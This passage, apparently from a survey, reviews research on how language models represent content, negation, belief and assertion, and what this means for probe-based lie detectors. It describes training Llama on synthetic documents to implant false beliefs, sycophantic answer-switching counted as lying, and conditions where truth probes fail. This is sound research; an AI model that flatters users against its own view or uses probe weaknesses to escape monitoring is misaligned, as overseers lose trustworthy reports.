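Simple probes first identify the names, countries, jobs and foods in the text. The procedure then compares the binding part of each country, job or food with that of every name, and assigns the country, job or food to the best match. To find the binding parts, the researchers erased the difference between two name-country pairs, so that the model's answers about who lived where were no better than chance, and then searched for small changes to the vectors that restored the right answers.

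Swapping 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions between two names was enough to make the model swap their countries in its answers, while the names and countries themselves stayed the same. The truth-direction experiments have not yet shown this kind of selective change for polarity.

The model was Tulu-2-13B, an assistant built on LLaMA-2. The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. Each text contained six propositions about two people. Each score below is the number of propositions in both the text and the decoded set, divided by the number in either, so 1 is a perfect match.

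| Text | Model's answers | Probes | Model's answers after "Always answer the opposite." | Probes after "Always answer the opposite." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

In another test, the researchers trained the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. Its answers then scored 0.00, but the probes still scored 0.68. In a third test, the text gave people jobs that went against gender stereotypes. The answers and the probes both became less accurate, though the probes' accuracy fell less. The bias seems to have affected both how the model represented the text and how it answered.

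This is the closest anyone has come to showing that a model represents content separately from what it outputs. The probes recover particular propositions, which stay almost the same when an instruction or further training changes the model's answers. However, every sentence in the main tests states something as fact. The procedure assigns every job it finds to a name and cannot record "not", "if" or "Laura thinks". It would probably decode "Greg is a nurse" from "If Greg is a nurse, he works nights". That would be correct as content, but someone using the probe as a monitor would wrongly conclude that the model treats "Greg is a nurse" as true.

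### Reports of false beliefs

Attribution is easiest to test when the content is false. Someone who writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" should get the answer "yes", even if X is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on questions about belief, knowledge and fact. The models did better with beliefs attributed to a third person (80.7%) than with the user's own (54.4%).

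A later version of the study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a Nature Asia press release about the study, reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief was attributed to a third person, as in "Mary believes that…", falsehood reduced accuracy by 1.6% in the newer models and 15.5% in the older ones. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, gives the newer models' accuracy as 95% on a third person's false beliefs and 62.6% on the user's.

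The newer models can therefore treat a false content as something Mary believes. It would be odd if they could represent attribution for Mary but not for the user, so the failure probably lies in how they take the question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, support this explanation with tests of ten open models, which they asked to confirm users' beliefs in 18 different wordings. They added instructions that required or forbade checking the facts. Accuracy on false claims changed as follows:

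| User's wording | No instruction | Checking required | Checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Telling a model not to check facts teaches it nothing about belief, so the models must already have been able to answer many of these questions. Without any instruction, the models did worse with "I seriously doubt" when the claim was true than when it was false. This also fits the explanation that they confuse questions about belief with questions about fact, since a model checking facts will tend to say "no" when asked whether someone doubts a true claim. But about a fifth or more of the answers were still wrong when the models were told not to check facts, so this confusion may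 not explain all the errors.

Nguyen and Salim found that models that failed to confirm that someone held a false belief attended more to the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, weakening this attention raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed small, mixed or no effects.

The study didn't include the strongest commercial models. The forum post *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results for some of them on a harder test, which gives credit only if a model correctly answers every version of a question about what a character knows. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023 and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people. Keeping track of who knows what in a long conversation requires much more than marking a clause as someone's belief, so this gap doesn't show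 that models fail to mark it.

### Belief and reality inside the model

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where a model separates what a character believes from what is true. Their prompts include statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model continues "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

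The researchers searched for small parts of the model's vectors that change its answer when replaced with the same part from another prompt. At the word for the colour, they found a part, which they call a value slot, that holds the colour and nothing else that matters for the answer. When they trained the slot to change what the model says about Anna's belief, it also changed what the model says about reality, with 87–95% of its usual effect.

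They found another part at the end of the question, which they call a router. The model normally completes "The cup is" with the real colour. When they inserted a belief router taken from a prompt about a different object in a different colour, the model gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be every time, and never the colour from the other prompt. A separate router did the same for reality. The routers also matter when nothing is inserted. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut correct answers about beliefs from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%.

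This evidence is stronger than a probe's because the researchers could change the colour without changing whose version the model reported, and vice versa. In one model, a router trained with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". However, the experiments use only a few templates, models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and arbitrary facts supplied by the prompt, mostly about colours. One secondary control also failed on the Qwen models. Nobody has tested whether the same routers work when a user's false belief, such as one about geography, conflicts with what the model learned in training.

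The colour word carries other information besides the slot. In one model, a linear probe there identified perfectly whether the colour came from a belief clause or a reality clause. But this may reflect little more than the words "Anna believes" a few tokens earlier, and the part that controls the answer doesn't carry this information. So the model seems to select between belief and reality when a question requires it, rather than rely on a label stored with the colour.

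### Fictional statements

Unlike belief reports, fiction often contains no word like "believes". In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is true only in a cartoon. They used a probe developed by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who had proposed a separate signal for "neither true nor false", and trained it to separate true statements from all others in 16 models. Then they relabelled some of the other statements as true, retrained the probe and counted how many of its classifications changed.

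| Domain | Invented names relabelled | Fiction relabelled | Random vectors relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Medicines | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Word meanings | 40.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |

(The counts behind the 8.2% actually come to 9.0%.)

The models did not change, so these figures describe how their vectors are arranged. Fictional statements lie far from true ones, and a retrained probe can classify them as true without moving its boundary much. Statements with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", lie close to ordinary true and false statements, so relabelling them pushes the boundary through the middle of the ordinary statements. For cities, the average distance from true statements was 2.28 for fiction, 0.58 for invented names and 0.40 for false statements.

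Dies and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since the models' training data includes stories about Bikini Bottom but nothing about Norminsk. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that models mark fiction as not asserted. The fictional statements differ from the others in their subjects and in which letters tend to occur together, and a model could distinguish them by those differences. A better test would compare the same sentence, such as "Paris is in Spain", in an encyclopedia and in a novel.

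*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) comes nearer to this comparison. It measured how a model's representation of factual claims shifts after different kinds of text. The shift was large after conversations in which the model had apparently played a role, and very small after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story in which a language model with the tested model's name becomes conscious produced a somewhat larger shift, but still much less than the role-play did. The representation therefore doesn't shift to match everything the model reads. However, there were only two stories, and they differ from the role-play in other ways besides how openly fictional they are.

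### The same words asserted and read aloud

The most direct behavioural test of force keeps the words the same and changes what the speaker does with them. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true but is absurd to assert, because someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 recent models 200 sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" and asked whether what the speaker, Robin, said made sense. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read out the line on a worksheet and add a comment, and Robin says the same words. The sentence then makes sense, because Robin is only reading the first half and asserts the second.

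Reading aloud raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. The same setting raised acceptance of ordinary sensible sentences by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which isn't on the worksheet, fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the models therefore took account of which clause Robin was only reading aloud.

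The models may have been recalling a textbook example, since the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what a speaker in a given situation could say and, separately, what situations a speaker could be in, given what they said. The two sets of answers didn't match. When a speaker had evidence that the gate was closed but believed it was open, the models answered that the speaker would only say it isn't closed. But when given the paradoxical sentence, they accepted that this same speaker could have said it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and don't derive it from what assertion requires of a speaker. Nobody has studied what changes inside these models when Robin reads instead of asserting.

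### A general marker of assertion

A general marker would have to respond in the same way to if-clauses, belief reports and fiction. The best candidate is in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion paper to the work on Anna's cup. The paper reports that, in three families of models, a part trained to control one kind of context (counterfactual, belief, fictional or temporal) also controls the others well above chance.

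Temporal contexts make it hard to interpret this mechanism as a marker of assertion. Someone who says that the cup was blue last year asserts it as firmly as someone who says that it is red now. If the same mechanism covers both last year's cup and the one Anna imagines, it more likely tracks which situation a clause describes than whether the speaker is committed to it. Tracking the situation would be enough to answer most questions about a text, because a model that represents a clause as part of what Anna imagines can avoid reporting it as true without representing assertion.

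Geach contrasts "Ann has pointed out that", which commits the writer to what follows, with "Ann thinks that", which doesn't. His contrast suggests a way to test whether a probe detects assertion or only embedding. A researcher could train the probe to separate plain assertions from if-clauses and lines of fiction, then test it on sentences of Geach's two kinds. If it detects assertion, it should group the "has pointed out" sentences with the plain assertions. If it groups both kinds with the if-clauses, it has only learned whether content is part of a larger sentence or story.

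## What next-token training rewards

Whether a model keeps content, polarity and force apart should depend partly on whether doing so helps it predict text. During pretraining, the program adjusts the model's weights to reduce a single number, the cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln P(token, given the tokens before it)

where the sum runs over the N tokens of the training text. This is average surprisal, measured here in nats (natural logarithms) instead of bits. A model that gave the next token a probability of 0.9 loses 0.11 nats on it, and a model that gave it 0.02 loses 3.9.

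### The cost of ignoring "not"

Suppose that "bird" follows "A robin is a" with probability 0.9 and "A robin is not a" with probability 0.02, and that 1 in 20 such sentences contains the "not". A model that can't tell the two apart does best by always predicting the average,

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.856

If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the average losses in nats are:

| Sentences | Model that uses "not" | Model that ignores "not" | Difference |
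|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative (95%) | 0.325 | 0.334 | 0.009 |
| Negated (5%) | 0.098 | 1.902 | 1.804 |
| All | 0.314 | 0.412 | 0.098 |

Ignoring "not" raises the average loss by about 0.10 nats per prediction, and over nine tenths of this increase comes from the negated sentences. If only 1 in 1,000 sentences contained "not", ignoring it would still add about 2.2 nats to the loss on each negated sentence, but the average increase would drop to 0.002 nats. Training would then put little pressure on the model to fix this error until it had fixed larger ones. This fits what Zhang and colleagues saw when they made negated film verdicts rarer.

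The loss measures how well a model predicts what people write, which isn't always the same as what is true. People write "A robin is not a bird of prey", so a good model should give "bird" some probability after "A robin is not a". A test based only on the next word would count this as an error.

The loss depends only on the model's output probabilities. If the two invented models from the start give the same probabilities on the training text, they have the same loss, even though one has a slot for every whole sentence and the other has vectors of the form h = c + s·v. So the loss rewards sensitivity to negation, but not any particular format for representing negation.

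### Separate parts or memorised phrases

A format can still matter indirectly, because a model has a limited number of weights. With a million contents, the slot model needs two million slots, while a model with separate directions needs a million content vectors and one direction for polarity. This only halves the storage, but the saving grows with each added distinction. With five yes-or-no properties, such as whether the writer negates the content or attributes it to someone else, the slot model needs 32 million slots, while the model with separate directions needs a million content vectors and five directions.

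Having to predict new sentences also favours representing what is asserted separately from whether it is asserted. Most pretraining text is usually used only once or a few times, so the model is nearly always predicting sentences it hasn't been trained on. If its training text includes the fact that Lima is in Peru but no sentence that begins "Lima is not in", the model can predict the word after that phrase well only by combining what it has learned about Lima with what it has learned about "not".

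For frequent phrases, training rewards memorisation instead. A phrase that occurs a million times counts a million times in the loss, and common phrases often break the general rule. For example, "not only" doesn't negate what follows, and "not bad" usually means fairly good. Storing such phrases whole takes little space and gives better predictions. BERT's success with "isn't very" in Ettinger's test may have come from this kind of memorisation.

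A model can do both, and we should probably expect it to use a general rule for the many rare contents and stored phrases for the common ones. A shortcut that is usually right can also remain alongside a better method, as may have happened with the late attention heads that Zhou and colleagues trace to pretraining.

Force affects the loss on the next word less than polarity does. Putting "if" in front of "Paris is in" hardly changes which word comes next, but it changes what comes later. A writer who has only supposed that Paris is in Spain may go on to say where it really is, while a writer who has asserted it will probably build on it. Training therefore rewards tracking assertion only if later text depends on whether the claim was asserted.

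### True sentences next to true sentences

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that later text also depends on the truth of earlier statements. Their "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict the second.

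Their evidence from real text is weak. They used a collection of articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certainly false", and pairs of these from the same article were about twice as common as chance would predict. But the labels follow a scheme called FactBank, in which an event is certainly false if the text says it did not happen, as in "Nobody was injured". A writer who says this may well be telling the truth. The count therefore shows that denials cluster, but the hypothesis needs false statements to cluster.

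The hypothesis is plausible anyway, and the researchers worked out what would follow from it. Their artificial text consists of four-token examples such as "France Paris Italy Rome", with a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and its attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. ("Correct" means only that the attribute is the usual one for that subject in the data.) If there are A possible attributes and A is large, a model that has memorised the facts has these losses on the last token:

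| Model | Correct examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first pair | −ln ρ | ln A − ln(1 − ρ) |
| Uses the first pair to judge the second | 0 | ln A |

On average, using the first pair saves

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

which is 0.69 nats when half the examples are correct, 0.50 when 80% are, and only 0.056 when 99% are. So truth is worth encoding whenever some of the text is false, but not by much if falsehoods are rare.

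### How a very small transformer encodes truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs on this text. In the version they could analyse mathematically, the subject "France" adds "Paris" to the vector as a prediction and subtracts "France". The attribute "Paris" does the reverse, adding "France" and subtracting the prediction "Paris". After a correct pair, everything cancels. After "France Rome", four pieces remain:

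Paris − France + Italy − Rome

The vector is therefore longer after a false pair. The model then normalises every vector, dividing it by its length, so anything else in the vector shrinks more when the pair is false. This includes a fixed component that marks the position in the text. If all the weights in the example are 1, this component is 0.71 after a correct pair and 0.58 after a false one, so a linear probe can separate correct pairs from false ones. The same scaling makes the model more confident about the next attribute after a correct pair, which reduces its loss.

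When the researchers trained all the weights on 512 subjects, with 1% of the examples random, learning had two phases. The model memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of text. A truth direction emerged abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model began predicting the memorised attribute with less confidence after a false pair. The truth direction appeared later when random examples were rarer, and it did not appear without them. Small transformers with MLPs went through the same phases when the researchers trained them on English sentences arranged in true pairs and false pairs.

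Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on ordinary text, learned more gradually. The researchers took copies saved during training and gave each one several factual statements, with the earlier ones either all true or all false:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC for true or false context | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
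| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 | 0.421 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

All three measures rise together at first, so memorising facts and encoding truth are not clearly separate stages. The researchers also found no sign that normalisation creates the truth direction in Pythia. The small transformer is therefore better evidence for why a model would encode truth than for how large models do it.

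Llama-3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. After two true statements about the languages people speak, the model gave the correct ending of a third statement roughly 4.6 times the probability it gave after two false ones. When the first two were false, adding the truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise this probability again, so the model seems to use this direction to predict whether the text that follows will be true.

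None of these experiments included negation, and the small transformer's circuit would not handle it. "France" and "Paris" cancel out whether a sentence says that Paris is in France or that it isn't, so the circuit detects something like the truth of the content, which t_P follows. But a writer who says that Paris is not in France is as unreliable as one who says that it is in Spain, so it is the truth of the whole sentence, which t_G follows, that helps to predict the next one. A model that began with such a circuit would have to combine its result with "not". This would produce a shift like the one from t_P to t_G that Poulis and colleagues found across Llama's layers. Adding "not" to the artificial text would be an easy test of this idea.

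### Truthfulness as a property of authors

In that artificial text, false attributes are random, but real falsehoods are often popular, and people who believe one may believe others. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models learn about truth by learning about groups of authors. Encyclopedias and good newspapers agree on many topics and may also share a style. A model that recognises the group can predict what a member will say on a new topic. The paper uses the word "persona" for what members of a group have in common.

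The researchers tested this on Alpaca, an assistant model based on LLaMA, with questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. A probe on the question alone could predict better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. This is only weak evidence for personas, because the probe's best F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%, and the probe may have picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

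They also trained Alpaca on truthful or untruthful answers and tested it on unrelated questions. People judged the answers as follows:

| Training | Truthful on new TruthfulQA questions | Truthful on another set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 15.2% | 45.3% |

A model can't learn about the climate from the truth about blood types and personality, so something more general must have changed. But on the second set, the gain from truthful training is well within the margin of error, and only the loss from untruthful training is clear. Joshi and colleagues mention that the right answer in TruthfulQA is often "no", which a model could learn to answer by default.

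Their best evidence comes from small transformers trained on invented arithmetic. Each operator has one meaning that the researchers call true and another they call false, and each equation starts with the name of the "agent" who wrote it. In one version, some agents nearly always use the true meanings and others nearly always use the false ones. In the other, each agent is truthful about different operators, so there is no truthful group. Probes that predict whether the model will answer truthfully worked better on new operators when the group existed. The model also predicted that an agent who had been truthful about three operators would be truthful about a fourth, but only in the version with the group.

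The "true" meanings were true only because the researchers labeled them that way. The model learned which agents form a group, and it would have learned the same if the labels had been swapped. If pretraining works like this, models represent truth because accurate authors agree across topics, and they should represent other large groups with shared beliefs in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues feared that representations of such groups would mislead methods such as CCS.

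Probes could also read both answers from the arithmetic model, whichever agent was writing. For the most truthful agent, they read the true answer with 100% accuracy and the false one with 79%, while control probes for unrelated answers reached 46% and 24%. The model seems to compute both answers and then output one depending on the agent. Steele, Wen and Han found a similar arrangement for Anna's cup, where a router selects what the model reports.

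Both accounts suggest that next-token training rewards a model for separating content from assertion, although neither paper tests this. A reliable textbook may say "Suppose that Paris were in Spain" or report that Ann thinks Paris is in Spain, and neither is a reason to expect errors in the next chapter. A model that treated every false clause as a sign that the writer is unreliable would predict the rest of the book badly. Researchers could repeat the Llama experiment with the false statements inside if-clauses or belief reports. If the model tracks what the writer asserts, these embedded statements should lower the probability of a correct ending much less than plain false statements do.

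### Learning more from reliable sources

Training on a text also changes what the model says later, when the text is no longer in its context. A sensible learner would absorb more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models do this.

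In one experiment, researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, a random string that stands for a source. They also trained the model on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did. The answers fitted the person named ("Queen" for Cleopatra) when the definition had one tag, but never when it had the other. In a second stage, the model was trained only on definitions of new aliases, each with one of the two tags.

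Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The second stage contained no questions, so its loss did not reward this difference. The model also predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well. It had apparently learned in the first stage to rely more on definitions with the reliable tag. The effect was small but appeared in several models, and it became noticeable in Pythia models at about one billion parameters.

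The tags may have come to mean something like "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this interpretation insightful but don't think it explains the result. In a side experiment, they skipped the first stage and used the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model was better at naming the person behind an alias after "is" definitions. On questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived, it learned no more from "is" definitions than from "is not" definitions. This single experiment, reported in a footnote, suggests that a model can learn some of what a sentence denies as well as what it asserts.

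Another result complicates the explanation based on trust. When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it answered more accurately when the definition had a brand-new tag than when it had the reliable one. The researchers could not explain why, and they caution that they used only toy datasets.

### Training on documents marked as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied text that looks much more like ordinary training data. For each false claim, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents supporting it, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, and another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

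The trained models relied on the plausible claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They mostly kept to these claims when told to reason from first principles and when debating another model. Ordinary truth probes classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. In a smaller model, a stricter probe could still distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from real facts, but not the most plausible ones. This probe partly used a feature that responds to hypothetical scenarios, so some implanted claims may resemble suppositions inside the model. It also used signs of how ordinary a text is, which the unusual wording of the documents could explain.

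Replacing invented experts and institutions with real ones, or removing them, made little difference to how strongly the models held a claim. The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document, saying that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. This weakened the models' belief only in blatant falsehoods, and a longer notice that listed exactly what was false did no better. Yet when asked, the models easily identified such documents as untrustworthy.

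A model can therefore register that a text is false while reading it and still learn the content as fact, probably because of the training loss. After the notice, the document discusses baking at 450°F for several hundred words, and the model predicts those words better if it has learned the claim. Nothing later in the text depends on the notice. In the experiment with tags, by contrast, the first stage included questions whose answers depended on the source. The two studies also differ in scale, and 40,000 documents may be enough to outweigh a small effect of the source.

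One kind of warning did work. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the prompt listed the false claims and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer held the claims. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. A simpler explanation is that the model could copy the claims from the prompt instead of learning them, but this is only partial, because the longer notices also summarised the false claims and did not have the same effect. An instruction to pretend also makes the false answers that follow easier to predict, whereas a notice that the claims are false makes them harder to predict. If the training loss accounts for the difference in effect, notices should start to work once later text depends on them, for example if each false document ends with questions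 and correct answers.

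## What this means for detecting dishonesty

A false statement isn't always a lie. Someone who says that Paris is in Spain may be mistaken or may be an actor speaking a line. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, trace the usual definition to the philosopher Don Fallis: an AI lies if "it states something it believes to be false". Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, treat a model as believing whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie.

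A lie detector therefore needs to measure both whether the model represents a statement as true and whether the model is asserting it.

| | Put forward as true | Spoken in a role or a story |
|---|---|---|
| Model holds it true | honest, even if mistaken | a true line in a play |
| Model holds it false | a lie | a false line in a play |

Truth probes can at best distinguish the rows. Nobody has yet found a general marker of assertion that would distinguish the columns. A detector must also track the truth of the whole sentence. If it tracked only the content, it would flag the honest statement "Paris is not in Spain" as dishonest, because the content, "Paris is in Spain", is false.

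### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

If chatbots never assert anything, they cannot lie. Freiman and Miller argued in 2020 that machines can assert, using the example of an airport loudspeaker. An employee who reads out an announcement makes an assertion. If a computer produces the same announcement over the same loudspeaker, passengers learn the same thing in the same way, which suggests that the computer's announcement is an assertion too.

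Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, quotes their argument and rejects its conclusion. When people pass on knowledge by asserting, the speaker considers what the hearer wants from the conversation and acts accordingly. Almotahari calls this discursive respect, and holds that we owe respect in return to anyone who shows it to us. On this view, we owe present language models no such respect, so they can't be showing it to us, and without it they can't assert. People may still learn things from them, perhaps as they learn the time from a reliable clock. The step from what we owe a model to what it can do is doubtful. If a model did behave like a cooperative speaker in every way, we could equally conclude that we owe it respect.

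Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, distinguish two requirements for assertion: a speaker's outputs must have the function of describing something, and its hearers must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model with only pretraining fails the first requirement, while a model fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first but fails the second. A dishonesty detector needs only the first to hold, because whether users can sanction a model doesn't affect what a probe can find in its vectors. Outputs can also mislead people without being assertions, as when somebody rigs a clock to show the wrong time.

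### Consistency under negation

A truth reading should reverse when someone adds "not". Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, turned this requirement into scores for probes trained with contrast-consistent search. They paired harmful statements about social groups with safe ones, in one dataset always by adding or removing a "not", and put "Yes" or "No" after each. The probe gives each of the four versions a number between 0 and 1. With s for the safe statement and h for the harmful one, the contradiction index is

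CI = p(s, yes)·p(h, yes) + p(s, no)·p(h, no)

and polar consistency is

PC = ±½[(p(s, yes) − p(h, no))² + (p(s, no) − p(h, yes))²]

The sign is negative when the "Yes" versions favour one statement and the "No" versions favour the other. In an invented example of a good result, the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful one 0.11 with "Yes" and 0.89 with "No". CI is then 0.17 and PC is 0.001. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a PC of 0, but its CI is 0.5.

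The study covered 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. The scores depend on how "not" changes a sentence. When the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" as a control, PC changed by 0.274 on average and CI by 0.322 in the larger models, while writing the pairs differently changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. "Not" was also about equally common in harmful and safe statements, so the probes could not have succeeded just by detecting the word.

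The consistency is modest, however. Only 28% of the larger models' layers and 1.6% of the smaller models' layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy. The median CI at that accuracy was 0.41, much closer to the 0.5 of an uninformative probe than to 0.17. The statements also differ in harmfulness, which "not" reverses just as it reverses truth, so a good score doesn't show that the probe detects truth. Failing this test rules out a probe as a reliable measure of truth, but a probe that passes may still be useless for detecting lies.

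### Five kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well linear probes trained on one kind of truth detect other kinds. The five kinds were truth by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical truth, truth within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), and moral judgments about short descriptions of actions. They trained the probes on vectors from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the model's reply.

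Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of truth it was trained on and transferred well to the other four. Probes trained on ordinary facts grouped the statement that someone carried a ring to Mordor with the truths, although it is true only in fiction. This matters for lie detection because it means a truth probe doesn't distinguish fiction from what the speaker is asserting.

Azizian and colleagues had found that truth probes for different tasks point in very different directions. Ying and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine between two probes a and b with

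cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the test vectors, so that dimensions in which the vectors hardly vary count for little. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. It does show that two probes can look almost unrelated and still agree about nearly every sentence.

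The probes failed on sycophantic lying, where their AUROC was about 0.55. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again after a user with impressive credentials had named an answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. In the honest cases, the user named the answer the model had already given.

Some of these switches may not be lies. The model may have changed its view because a Stanford physicist disagreed with it, and it switched less often when it was confident or had been right. But the results were similar when the researchers kept only the questions it had been confident about, or only those it had answered correctly. A probe trained on all the datasets together also worked on the sycophantic cases, so the vectors still distinguish the model's original answer from the one it adopted, though this doesn't show which of the two the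 model treats as true.

Ying and colleagues then looked for shared directions by training a probe on all the datasets together, removing its direction from the vectors and training again. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 across the datasets. After removing the directions shared by all or several datasets, they found others that worked on one dataset but hardly better than chance on the rest. They conclude that both general and specialised truth directions exist.

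The general direction seems to play little part in producing true answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers shifted the vectors along various directions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Specialised directions raised this difference by only 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by only 0.07. The test is a little unfair to a general truth direction, because this one came partly from sycophantic answers, and the direction specific to those lowered the difference even more. Still, a direction that is useful for monitoring a model may not help make it truthful.

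Post-training also moved sycophancy further from the other kinds of falsehood in the models' representations. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The Qwen models showed the same change only with a more strongly regularised probe. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change could explain why chat models flatter users more, but they didn't test whether it does. A probe checked on a base model therefore needs checking again after post-training.

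### Pretending to be dishonest

Another dataset tests content against force most directly. In it, true and false statements follow the request "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". "Paris is in France" has the same words, content and truth value with or without this request, and only what the speaker is doing changes. A reading of truth should therefore stay the same, while a reading of force should change.

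Ying and colleagues labeled the true statements as lies, because a user who asks for dishonesty expects falsehoods. But by Fallis's definition, saying something you believe is true is not lying. With these labels, a probe that tracked truth would score close to 0 on these data, and one that tracked whether the statement fits the role would score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither. The request to pretend almost removed their ability to tell true from false. Part of this loss may come from the prompt itself, since even adding "Answer:" can shift a model's truth direction.

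In the other direction, a probe trained on the pretence data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. The score is below 0.5 because the labels were reversed, so it doesn't show that pretending reverses truth inside the model. With the labels corrected, the same probe separates true from false statements with an AUROC of about 0.72. Some of what marks a statement as true during the pretence therefore also marks it as true outside, which is modest evidence for a truth reading that doesn't depend on force.

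The probe trained on all the data also worked on the pretence data. This required it to score true statements as honest in ordinary conversation and as dishonest in the role, which is an exclusive-or of truth and pretence. The model's vectors must therefore contain a direction that combines the two, much as t_P combines truth with polarity. Training on such a mixture may produce an excellent detector of replies that go against what the user expects, but researchers should be careful about calling it a truth direction.

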